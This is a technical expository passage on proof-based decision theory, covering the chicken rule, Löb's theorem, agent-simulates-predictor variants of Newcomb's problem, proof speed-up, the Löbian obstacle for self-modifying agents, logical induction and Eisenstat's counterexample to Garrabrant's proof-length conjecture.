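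For each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proves any false payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action, and from this it proves every payoff for the action. The agent then stores the payoff it tests first. Benson-Tilsen's theorem states that the agent's choice depends only on these two payoffs for each action.

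In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the five and action 2 be taking the ten, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10. Suppose the first payoff the agent tests is 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2.

1. PA proves that the five brings 5, so the agent stores 5 for it.
2. If PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, it also proves that the ten brings 0. The agent tests 0 first, so it stores 0 for the ten.
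3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five and leaves the ten.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent leaves the ten, then the agent leaves the ten". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent leaves the ten.
5. The condition in step 2 therefore holds, and the agent takes the five.

If the agent tests 10 first for the ten, it stores 10 in step 2, and step 3 fails. The theorem gives the choice for every combination:

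| First payoff tested for the ten | Five tested at 0 first | Five tested at 5 first | Five tested at 10 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the ten | takes the five | takes the five |
| 5 | takes the ten | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 10 | takes the ten | takes the ten | takes the ten |

With two actions, the agent picks the worse one when that action's true payoff and first-tested payoff are both higher than the better action's first-tested payoff. Proof length doesn't matter here, because with an oracle a proof of a googolplex symbols is as useful as a proof of ten. The remaining defect comes entirely from the order of the tests.

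The remedy is to start every list with a value above all possible payoffs, which Benson-Tilsen writes as ∞. No action brings ∞, so PA can prove that an action does so only by refuting the action. The agent would then store ∞ and take an action that PA had refuted, which is the chicken rule in another form. If the payoffs have a maximum, the agent can start with that. A corollary states that these are the only orders that guarantee the best payoff when the designer knows the possible payoffs but not which action brings which. With any lower starting value, the agent could reject an action because another brings somewhat more than that value, even though the rejected action would bring more still.

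That last step requires a still higher payoff, which a short list may not include. If the only payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, an agent that tests 10 first for action 1 and 5 first for action 2 also gets the best payoff in every case. It wrongly rejects action 2 only if action 1 yields more than 5, which means it yields 10. The corollary holds when payoffs have no upper bound, as its proof assumes.

The result also explains why Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, which tries outcomes from best to worst, needs no separate chicken rule. If PA refuted an action, the algorithm would find a proof that this action brings the best outcome, which it tries first. It would then take the refuted action unless it had already found another that brings the best outcome, in which case the refutation does no harm.

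### An action that pays only if the agent might take it

The corollary assumes that the world responds only to the agent's action. In 2015 Fallenstein described a world that also responds to what PA can prove about the agent. With payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, it looks like this:

```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 1": return 0
    return 10
```

Action 1 seems better, because if the agent takes it, PA cannot have proved that A() ≠ 1, so the agent receives 10. A program that always returns 1 receives 10. Suppose the agent uses the best-to-worst algorithm, searches for proofs in PA, and tries action 1 before action 2 at each payoff. Let C be the sentence "if A() = 1, then PA proves 'A() ≠ 1'".

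1. Suppose PA proves C. The world program then lets PA prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 0".
2. Suppose also that A() = 1. PA proves that action 2 brings 5, so the search ends there at the latest. To have returned 1, the agent must have found a proof that action 1 brings 10 or 5.
3. Either payoff conflicts with the 0 in step 1, so PA proves "A() ≠ 1". This makes C true.
4. PA can carry out these steps, so it proves "if PA proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

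PA therefore proves that action 1 brings 0. The agent cannot take action 1, because by C, PA would then have proved a falsehood. It takes action 2 instead and receives 5.

Fallenstein explained the result through models, the structures in which all the axioms of PA are true. Some models contain infinitely large elements in addition to the ordinary numbers, and one of these elements can serve as the code of a proof that does not actually exist. PA proves a conditional when it holds in every model, so an agent of this kind judges action 1 by the models in which it takes action 1. The chicken rule guarantees that there is at least one. In this world, the only such models are those in which PA "proves" that the agent avoids action 1 and the agent takes it because of that proof, and the agent receives 0 in all of them.

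Fallenstein asked how much this should count against the agent. Every agent fails in some world, such as one built to punish whatever that agent does. A stronger theory also helps. If the same algorithm searches in PA + Con(PA), it first checks whether the theory proves that action 1 brings 10. If PA proved that this agent avoids action 1, the stronger theory would prove it too, and the first check would succeed. The agent would take action 1, and PA could verify this, so PA would be inconsistent. Since Con(PA) rules that out, PA + Con(PA) proves that action 1 brings 10, and the agent takes it. But a designer can write a new world that refers to the stronger theory instead.

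The lack of any warning troubled Fallenstein. When a theory cannot determine an action's payoff, the gap is visible and nobody expects the agent to choose well. Here, though, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the best one.

### The exception Slepnev was looking for

A finite version of this world appears to defeat the f(L) agent as well. It replaces the question about the agent with a question about PA's consistency, as in the world from *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, where one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. This argument is also a sketch that goes beyond the published discussion.

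```
U():
    if A() = 1: return 5
    check every PA proof of at most m symbols
    if one ends in a contradiction: return 0
    return 10
```

Let the agent search for proofs in PA, let Q again be "if A() = 2, then U() = 0", and let m be 2^(100^k) for some large k.

1. Suppose Q has a proof of at most k symbols. The intended proof for action 1 is short, so L is at most k. The guard then examines strings of fewer than 10^k symbols. The agent's whole run is short enough for PA to trace it in well under m symbols.
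2. Suppose also that A() = 2. One possibility is that the guard found a proof of "A() ≠ 2".
3. The other is that the agent preferred action 2. Its stored payoff for action 1 must be 5, because a false one would have set off the guard for action 1. So it found a proof that action 2 brings at least 5, and this proof and the proof of Q together refute "A() = 2".
4. In both cases PA refutes "A() = 2", while the trace from step 1 proves it. This gives a contradiction of at most m symbols. The world finds the contradiction and returns 0, so Q is true.
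5. PA can carry out this reasoning briefly for all large k. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then gives Q a proof of at most k symbols.

PA is sound, so Q is true. Since PA is consistent, the second branch returns 10, and Q can be true only if the agent does not take action 2. The agent therefore takes action 1 and receives 5, while a program that always took action 2 would receive 10.

The earlier obstacle does not arise, because this derivation does not need to show that the guard finds no refutation. If the guard does find a refutation of action 2, PA is inconsistent and the world returns 0, so Q holds. For the same reason, the search order causes no problem. A faster-growing f would only require a larger m. Turning this sketch into a proof would require checking the constants and the length of the formal version of step 1.

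The same agent does better in this world if Con(PA) is added to its axioms. Because m has a short description, PA + Con(PA) has a short proof that no contradiction exists up to m, and therefore a short proof that action 2 brings 10. The guard easily covers any refutation that a competing spurious proof would produce. The agent takes action 2 and receives 10, which is 5 more than it receives without the axiom. The facts and the program are the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the proof speed-up.

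### Self-ignorance and probability

When the chicken rule works, it does so by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice. Benson-Tilsen objected that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The corollary suggests that something like the rule may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every consequence of its axioms, and Benson-Tilsen took this as a reason to study agents without such complete knowledge.

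Soares and Fallenstein made a related criticism in their 2015 assessment, a shorter version of which appeared as *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They saw advantages in choosing by proof, which can find the agent's copies in the world, and they accepted the use of an oracle because the procedure was only meant to define the best choice. But they called the protection "self-referential trickery" that does not help when the algorithm evaluates a different program, such as the one that always returns Low. They asked whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose "High". If proofs correctly described what would follow from a choice, the description should not depend on which program makes the choice.

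The chicken rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. These agents cannot calculate an expected payoff for an action that has probability zero. The natural counterpart of the rule is to take any such action at once. Benson-Tilsen notes that this might give the action only an infinitesimal probability in a framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences.

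Assigning an action a positive probability can also mislead the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. When the agent assumes that it takes the best action, it concludes that it has been damaged and should pay to have itself reset. It therefore counts the cost of the reset against the best action, even though the action would not cause the damage.

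A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed a random element that exists only in the agent's reasoning. The agent would suppose that each copy of it had a small probability p of having been replaced by a program that acts at random. Slepnev doubted that this would solve Newcomb's problem if the replacements were independent, and he had the same doubt about an agent that really acts at random. A calculation supports this doubt. If p is 1% and the agent normally takes both boxes, the predictor's copy has only a 0.5% chance of having chosen one box, whatever the agent does. The expected payoff is then 5,000 for taking one box and 6,000 for taking both. The agent therefore keeps taking both boxes, and its low estimate for taking one box is correct only because it does so.

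## Agents and predictors that use theories of different strength, from 2011

An extra axiom can shorten an agent's proofs about the world, but it can also shorten another program's proofs about the agent. The standard example is a variant of Newcomb's problem called "Agent simulates predictor", which the AI researcher Gary Drescher posed in April 2010. In a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post about the problem, *Example decision theory problem*, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that had the same difficulty.

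In Drescher's variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows how the agent makes decisions but cannot run the agent's program. The agent can run the predictor's program, so it learns what the second box holds and treats the contents as settled. Taking both boxes brings 1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without running the agent's program, and it leaves the second box empty. The agent receives 1,000, although an agent that the predictor expected to take one box would have received 1,000,000.

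### A short search with strong axioms

In Slepnev's formal version, the agent searches a theory T for proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor examines proofs of up to N symbols, where N is far smaller than M, but its theory has the extra axiom Con(T). If it proves what the agent will do, it fills or empties the second box accordingly. It can reason as follows:

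1. The agent has enough time to trace the predictor's run, so it will prove that the second box holds some amount X. The predictor does not need to know X.
2. The agent will therefore prove that taking one box brings X and that taking both brings X + 1,000.
3. Suppose that the agent takes one box anyway. It must then have found another proof, that taking one box brings more than X + 1,000.
4. The two payoffs for one box contradict each other if the agent takes one box. T can prove that it does by tracing its run, so T is inconsistent.
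5. Con(T) rules this out, so the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the second box empty.

This argument must fit within N symbols. To trace the predictor's search, the agent needs a limit M of at least about 2^N, and the binary numeral for such an M would have about N digits. The example therefore works only if M has a short description, such as 2^(2^N). The predictor's proof can then be short, because it refers to the agent's search without carrying it out.

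T also proves that the agent takes both boxes, but only with a proof of at least about M symbols, since an agent like the one Slepnev described in 2010 cannot prove its own action with a proof much shorter than its limit. The sentence therefore has a short proof in T + Con(T) but only enormous proofs in T, which logicians call a speed-up. Slepnev remarked in 2012 that some statements have short proofs for the predictor but only long ones for the agent. His extreme case was the consistency of the agent's own theory, which the agent cannot prove at all.

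Some readers of the 2011 post thought the contest unfair. One pointed out that the agent cannot have a matching axiom, because two theories that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent. Suppose the agent's theory T has an axiom that the predictor's theory P is consistent, and P has an axiom that T is consistent. If P is inconsistent, T can prove that P yields a contradiction, which conflicts with T's axiom, so T is inconsistent too. This argument can be carried out in P, and together with P's axiom that T is consistent, it gives a proof in P of P's own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, P is then inconsistent, and therefore so is T. The same reader noted that without its advantage the predictor would find no proof of the agent's action.

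Another reader objected that the problem doesn't say what happens when the predictor finds no proof. In later versions, the predictor then leaves the box empty. A third reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N symbols leads to only 1,000. The agent could prove this, but it has no rule for acting on it, so it still compares the payoffs in the long proofs it has found. Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, to give the predictor a chance to work out the agent's choice. Nobody in that discussion knew how to make this a general rule.

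### Exchanging the theories

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post from 2015, compares two cases that differ only in whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. One uses PA and searches for proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the standard set theory, which proves that PA is sound, but searches only for proofs of up to N symbols. In both cases the agent tries payoffs from best to worst, as in Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm.

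Both cases rely on a lemma. Let A() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC can prove in about log N symbols that A() does so within N steps. Then ZFC can also prove, in about log N symbols, that A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1. If PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1, because PA is sound. If A() = 1, PA can prove it by tracing the program's run. A commenter under the post warned that the trace may be longer than it seems, because describing the computer's memory can take about N symbols at each of the N steps. This does not affect the lemma, because ZFC only has to prove that the trace exists.

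Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA. The agent fails to prove that it can get 1,001,000. It then proves that taking one box brings 1,000,000, because if it takes one box, PA proves that it does and the predictor fills the second box. The agent therefore takes one box. Because its search ends, PA can prove that it makes this choice, and the predictor fills the second box.

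If the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent can trace the predictor's whole run. If the predictor has filled the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings 1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the best payoff the agent proves is 1,000, again for taking both. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent with unlimited search receives 1,000, while the agent with limited search and stronger axioms receives 1,000,000.

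One commenter suggested that the PA agent may be right to take both boxes, since it has no proof that the predictor's theory is consistent. The commenter was still troubled that PA proves only that taking one box brings 0. If PA also proved that taking one box brings 1,000,000, the conflict would be a sign that the conditionals were spurious.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, removes the search limits from both the agent and the predictor. One has an oracle for everything ZFC proves. The other has an oracle for everything provable from PA plus all true sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation can check P for each number. As before, the agent gets the million if it has the ZFC oracle and loses it if the predictor has that oracle. The failure therefore doesn't require long proofs. When searches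 are finite, the speed-up lets a small predictor take the place of the oracle.

### Stopping early

In a later version, the predictor searches for a proof in PA + Con(PA), at most N symbols long, that the agent takes one box. It fills the second box only if it finds such a proof. The agent reasons in PA and has far more time.

An agent that stopped very early would do well. It could reason that if it takes one box now, its run is short enough for the predictor to trace, so the predictor will fill the box. The agent does not need to believe Con(PA) for this, because the predictor only has to find a proof that exists. But an agent that always stopped early would do badly in worlds that reward longer searches. To do well in both cases, an agent would need to recognise when stopping is better, by proving that it will receive at most 1,000 if it continues.

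The agent would have to find that proof early enough for the predictor to still trace the agent's run. The proof would also have to show that the predictor never reaches a false conclusion, because if the predictor wrongly expected the agent to take one box, the agent would get both amounts. It seems unlikely that any proof length meets both requirements.

Pudlák's conjecture supports this doubt, although it does not appear in the original argument. A PA proof that the predictor never errs within N symbols would also show that PA + Con(PA) has no proof of a contradiction within roughly N symbols. If the conjecture holds for these theories, no polynomial in N bounds the length of such PA proofs, so for infinitely many N they are longer than N. An agent that had examined a proof that long would have run too long for the predictor to trace it.

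### Two agents that differ by one axiom

Stronger axioms can also matter when nobody is predicting the agent. The finite consistency check that appeared to defeat Slepnev's guarded agent shows this clearly with a simpler agent. The published discussions do not contain the derivation, so every step appears below.

```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    check every PA proof of at most m symbols
    if one ends in a contradiction: return 0
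    return 10

A():
    search all proofs in T of at most k symbols
    if one proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

Let π be the finite consistency statement Con_PA(m). Since PA is consistent, π is true and action 1 would yield 10. Two agents differ only in their theory T, which is PA + Con(PA) for one and PA for the other.

The agent with PA + Con(PA) needs only a small limit:

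1. Its extra axiom gives π in about log m symbols.
2. The check in the world program is a finite loop. PA has a short proof that the loop ends and that it finds a contradiction exactly when π is false.
3. Together these prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 10" in at most c·log m symbols, for some constant c and large m. With any k above this, the agent takes action 1 and receives 10.

For the agent with PA, suppose that PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10" in s symbols, where s is at most k:

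1. The agent finds this proof and takes action 1.
2. PA can prove that the agent does so without tracing the search. It is enough to verify that a suitable proof exists. By a basic fact that Pudlák assumes for such theories, the verification has a length polynomial in s. Stating the limit k adds about log k symbols, which is negligible if k is below m.
3. PA now proves both "A() = 1" and "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", so it proves U() = 10. By the world's code, U() can be 10 only if π holds. PA has therefore proved π in a number of symbols polynomial in s and log m.
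4. By Friedman's lower bound, every PA proof of π has at least m^ε symbols. So s is at least m^δ, for some smaller constant δ above 0 and large m.

With any limit below m^δ, the PA agent finds no proof, takes action 2 and receives 5. Spurious proofs cannot change this, because the agent takes action 1 as soon as it finds any proof that action 1 brings 10.

Pudlák's upper bound implies that the PA agent succeeds once k reaches some fixed power of m. The table uses m = 2^1000 and ignores constant factors. Its values for δ (1/20) and the upper bound (m²) are only illustrative.

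| Limit k | Payoff with PA + Con(PA) | Payoff with PA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
| just under 2^50 (about 10^15) | 10 | 5 |
| between 2^50 and 2^2000 | 10 | 5 or 10; the bounds leave it open |
| above 2^2000 | 10 | 10 |

At k = 10,000, someone who watched only the choices might conclude that one agent prefers 10 to 5 and the other prefers 5 to 10, although both have the same payoffs written into the same code. Even multiplying k by a billion does not make the PA agent take the better action.

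### Beyond any computable factor

The gap between log m and a power of m is roughly exponential. PA does not prove Con(PA), so the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski applies, and it makes the gap larger than any computable function.

A program may not be able to check the sentence π that the theorem supplies. In that case, the world has to be a definition rather than a program, which Nesov's account of preference allows. U is 5 if the agent takes action 2. If it takes action 1, U is 10 when π is true and 0 when π is false.

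1. Choose any computable function g, however fast it grows.
2. Let n be the length of the shortest proof of π in PA + Con(PA). The agent with that theory needs a limit of at most some constant times n, since it only has to add the definition of U.
3. If the PA agent finds a proof within k symbols, the argument above turns it into a PA proof of π with at most q(k + n) symbols, where q is a fixed increasing polynomial.
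4. Let f(n) be q(g(n) + n), which is also computable. By the theorem, there is a π that PA proves, but only in more than f(n) symbols.
5. For this π, the PA agent finds no proof at any limit up to g(n). It takes action 2 and receives 5, while the other agent receives 10.

For example, g(n) could be a tower of n twos. A designer who leaves out the axiom therefore cannot compensate by using a computable rule to lengthen the search, because each such rule fails in some world. Since PA proves π, a large enough limit exists for each of these worlds. If π were Con(PA) itself, the PA agent would take action 2 at every limit.

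### When the added axiom is false

Con(PA) is a safe axiom for anyone who already relies on PA. If PA is sound, it is consistent, so Con(PA) is true and PA + Con(PA) is also sound. By the same argument, the designer can add the consistency of the new theory, and so on. Other axioms are riskier, and the speed-up theorems apply equally to false ones.

Suppose a designer adds the false axiom "PA has a contradiction of at most m symbols" and puts the agent in a world where action 1 gives 10 if there is such a contradiction and 0 otherwise. Action 2 still gives 5. The agent quickly proves that action 1 gives 10, takes it and receives 0. PA refutes the new axiom, so the agent's theory is inconsistent. But any contradiction in it would yield a PA proof of Con_PA(m) of polynomially related length. By the same lower bound that makes the true axiom useful, the shortest contradiction therefore has at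 least some fixed power of m symbols. At m = 2^1000 and k = 10,000, with the illustrative constants above, no search within the limit would find a contradiction.

Some false axioms can never be detected in this way. By Gödel's second theorem (which Saitou and Noguchi had verified in Lean by September 2024), PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent. An agent with this theory can prove that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will find one. If action 1 starts such a search and yields 10 when the search ends, the agent takes action 1 and waits forever.

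### What the Gödel machine assumes

The self-improving program described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) depends on its axioms in the same way. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching now brings more utility than continuing to search. Continuing to search leaves open every rewrite it might find later, so Schmidhuber calls the chosen rewrite globally optimal.

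The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Its proof relies on the claim that the machine cannot prove a rewrite is the best option when it is not. This claim requires the axioms to be sound, which is a stronger condition than consistency. With PA + not-Con(PA) among its axioms, a machine could prove that it should rewrite itself into a program that waits for a contradiction in PA.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the optimality is relative to the axioms. Even with unlimited resources, the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, for example because its axioms are too weak. A machine with limited resources must also ignore those it cannot prove useful within its time and space. Stronger axioms can ease both limits, because they can make new sentences provable and shorten proofs of old ones.

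The machine's search can find some long proofs faster than a search by length can, but it does not shorten them. It runs programs that write proofs, and gives each program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. A short program can write a very long proof if the proof has a regular pattern. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) gives an example. For suitable theories T, a program can write out a proof of Con_T(m) in time polynomial in m. The machine could then find the proof in time polynomial in m, up to a large constant factor, whereas a search by length would take time exponential in the length of the proof. The machine would still have to write down the whole proof, which has at least m^ε symbols.

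### Trusting a successor with stronger axioms

To adopt a stronger theory by rewriting itself, the machine would have to prove in its present theory that a version of itself with the new axioms would act well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analysed why this is difficult.

Their agent has a safe fallback action and a component, not fully trusted, that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it can prove in T that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Suppose the agent considers building a successor of the same design that uses a theory T′. From the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will either use its fallback or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. To conclude in T that the action really is at least as good,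 the agent also needs the principle "if T′ proves φ, then φ" for sentences φ of this kind.

If T′ is T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove the principle only if it proves φ for every action, and so proves that no action is worse than the successor's fallback. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described earlier. The same difficulty arises if T′ is stronger than T and contains it, because everything T proves is also a theorem of T′, so the principle for T′ implies the principle for T. A PA agent therefore cannot use this argument to justify a successor that uses PA + Con(PA), even though the successor would be sound and would find many proofs sooner.

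Simply adding the missing trust can lead an agent to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave the task to its next version, which will face the same choice. The agent reasons that the next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. Every version reasons this way, so nobody presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button at once.

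One partial solution starts with T₀ = ZFC and lets each Tₙ₊₁ add the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can justify rewriting itself to use T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another this way. Each rewrite also slows the agent down, because Tₙ₊₁ proves that Tₙ is consistent and so has much shorter proofs of the finite consistency statements about Tₙ than Tₙ does.

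Fallenstein and Soares consider another construction more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is sound for sentences of the form "at every time t, property P holds". A program must be able to check P at each time. For example, P could be "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. But the next theory cannot contain the present one, since the present theory would then prove its own consistency, so the agent still cannot add axioms and keep the old ones.

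A successor with a proof limit requires less trust, at least for claims that would have short refutations if they were false. For these claims, the present agent mainly needs to know that the successor's theory has no proof of a contradiction up to a length somewhat above the successor's limit. Results on finite consistency suggest which axioms the agent could accept in a successor. By the theorem of Freund and Pakhomov, PA can prove this bounded consistency for PA plus slow consistency, with proofs of length polynomial in the limit. If Pudlák's conjecture is true, PA has no polynomial-length proofs of it for PA + Con(PA).

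The obstacle also affects logics that don't involve proof search. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that Löb's derivation requires only that the agent can form self-referential sentences, draws the consequences of what it knows, knows every theorem of the logic, and knows that it knows what it knows. The standard logic of knowledge meets the last three conditions and adds the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Once it contains self-referential sentences, it implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. A modeller could use them to describe a reflective agent without contradiction, but they do not shorten proofs.

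### Graded belief instead of proof

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different approach, logical induction. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a theory's language and revises these probabilities each day as it learns more theorems. They describe the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must not allow any trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

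Under this condition, the market can price a theorem near 1 before its proof is found. Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem of PA each day. If the market kept pricing these theorems well below 1, a trader could buy shares in them and collect 1 for each when its proof was found. The price of the nth theorem on day n must therefore approach 1, even if the length of its shortest proof exceeds any chosen computable function of n. This result applies to the statements Con_PA(f(n)) for every computable f. It also applies to the finite consistency of any other consistent theory with a computable set of axioms, including PA + Con(PA), because PA can prove each such statement by checking every candidate proof of a contradiction.

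An agent could use these prices in the world with payoffs of 10 and 5. On day n, let m be 2^(2^n), and let p be the price of Con_PA(m). The agent expects 10p from action 1 and 5 from action 2, so it takes action 1 whenever p is above one half, which is every day from some day onwards. A PA proof of Con_PA(m) would have at least 2^(ε·2^n) symbols, which for n = 20 and ε = 1/10 is a number with more than 30,000 digits. The agent gets the benefit of the stronger axiom in these worlds without adopting it. For an inductor that learns the theorems of PA, the price of Con(PA) itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

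The method may also help with "Agent simulates predictor". Early prices can already support a high degree of trust in a predictor with a stronger theory, so an agent might use them to decide whether to go on thinking. It could then, for a while, both stop early and trust the predictor, which seemed impossible for an agent that relies on proofs. This is plausible but unproven. Garrabrant and colleagues did prove that their algorithm comes to trust its own future probabilities in a graded sense, which avoids the direct conflict with Löb's theorem. Graded belief alone is not enough for safe trust, since Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arose in an earlier probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues in almost the same form as in proof-based systems.

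The guarantees concern the long run and do not determine the day from which p stays above one half, so an agent facing a single world on a given day may still take the 5. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Finally, prices for sentences are not enough to work out what would follow from an action that the agent is nearly certain not to take. In Newcomb's problem with a stronger predictor, an agent that expects to take one box might treat taking both as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. It could then expect the second box to be full if it takes both, and its estimate for taking both would again depend on how confident it is that it will not do so.

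## Proof length as a test of what would have happened, from 2015

At a decision theory workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant suggested that proof lengths might show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

A theory that refutes a statement φ, such as "A() = 10", proves both "if φ, then ψ" and "if φ, then not ψ" for every sentence ψ, but the two proofs may differ greatly in length. In the five-and-ten problem, the intended proof that taking the ten yields 10 needs only one line of the world program, while a proof that it yields 0 has to use facts about the agent's own behaviour. Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is a "legitimate counterfactual consequence" of φ, meaning that ψ would have been true if φ had been.

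Most people at the workshop expected this conjecture to be false. They looked for a counterexample and failed so often that they began to call it the "Trolljecture". The conjecture gives a sufficient condition rather than a definition, so it doesn't settle cases where the two proofs have similar lengths. The lengths are similar whenever φ is easy to refute. For example, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to derive a contradiction from "5263 = 3126", and any sentence and its negation follow from that contradiction.

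### What Garrabrant left informal

A "legitimate counterfactual consequence" has no formal definition, so the idea had to be explained through examples. Garrabrant thought that a formal definition would solve many open problems in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one. "P = NP" is also a legitimate consequence of "3SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm" (3SAT is a standard hard problem in logic), whether or not P equals NP.

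Garrabrant suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample. The phrase could also mean shorter by more than some computable function, but if the conjecture claimed only that some such function works, no single pair of sentences could refute it.

Garrabrant also deliberately named no proof system. Suppose that PA has a short proof of "if φ, then ψ" and no proof of "if φ, then not ψ", but a stronger theory proves the second conditional in a few lines. That proof might be why we believe that ψ would not have followed. Garrabrant did not want to count this as a counterexample, since it relies on a theory left out of the comparison. Because of speed-up, the same problem also arises when PA does prove the second conditional, but only at enormous length. Leaving the system open avoids these unfair counterexamples, but the comparison can then give different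 results in two theories for the same φ and ψ, and the conjecture provides no way to choose between them.

### An action that pays 10 only if PA is consistent

The researcher Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, and gave a simpler version in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*:

```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if PA is inconsistent: return 0
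    return 10

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

The agent and its world are definitions rather than programs that could run, because the agent's search has no limit and no program can check that PA is consistent. The world with a finite consistency check, which distinguished two agents that differed by one axiom, is similar to this one but bounded.

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would have brought 10. But PA proves that action 1 would bring 0. The following steps slightly rearrange Eisenstat's argument.

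1. Suppose that A() = 1. By the agent's code, PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
2. That proof makes the agent's search succeed. PA can verify this, so PA also proves A() = 1.
3. PA therefore proves U() = 10. By the world's code, U() can be 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves Con(PA).
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA is then inconsistent.
5. The world therefore returns 0.

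PA can carry out all five steps, so it proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". But it does not prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". The theory PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent, and it proves that the agent's search succeeds, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything. It therefore also proves that the agent takes action 1 and that the payoff is 0. If PA proved that action 1 brings 10, this theory would be inconsistent. The search therefore fails, and the agent takes action 2 and receives 5.

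One conditional has a proof and the other has none, so the conjecture's condition holds on any reading of "much shorter". The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

Eisenstat gave a version in which both proofs exist, which avoids comparing a proof with a missing one. In it, the agent searches only proofs of at most n symbols. The five steps still work, and n appears in them only a few times, so the misleading proof consists of a fixed part and a part that grows like log n. PA can also prove that if the agent takes action 1, it receives 10. One proof traces the agent's finite run to show that A() = 2, so the conditional holds because its premise is false. Every proof of this conditional has more than n symbols. If one had n or fewer, the agent would find it and take action 1. PA would then prove that the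 agent did so and received 10, and hence would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

For n = 2^1000, the part of the misleading proof that depends on n takes a few thousand symbols, while a proof of the payoff of 10 takes more than 10^301 symbols.

### From the action back to its cause

Eisenstat traced the fault to the first step, which infers from "A() = 1" that the agent's search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step infers a cause from its effect. The inference is logically valid, but people don't evaluate hypothetical choices this way. Someone who asks what would happen if they pushed a barometer's needle to "storm" does not conclude that a storm is coming. In a causal network, a diagram of which variables influence which, the standard method is to cut a variable's links to its causes before setting its value, so that the change spreads only to its effects.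 Eisenstat's example showed that logic had no good counterpart to this method.

A follow-up to the workshop reached a similar result by testing provable implication against three axioms for causal counterfactuals. Provable implication satisfies two of them but can violate the third, reversibility, which requires that if x and w together lead to y, and x and y together lead to w, then x alone leads to y. Reversibility fails, for example, when y and w are provably equivalent but x implies neither, because both conditions are then met even though x alone does not lead to y.

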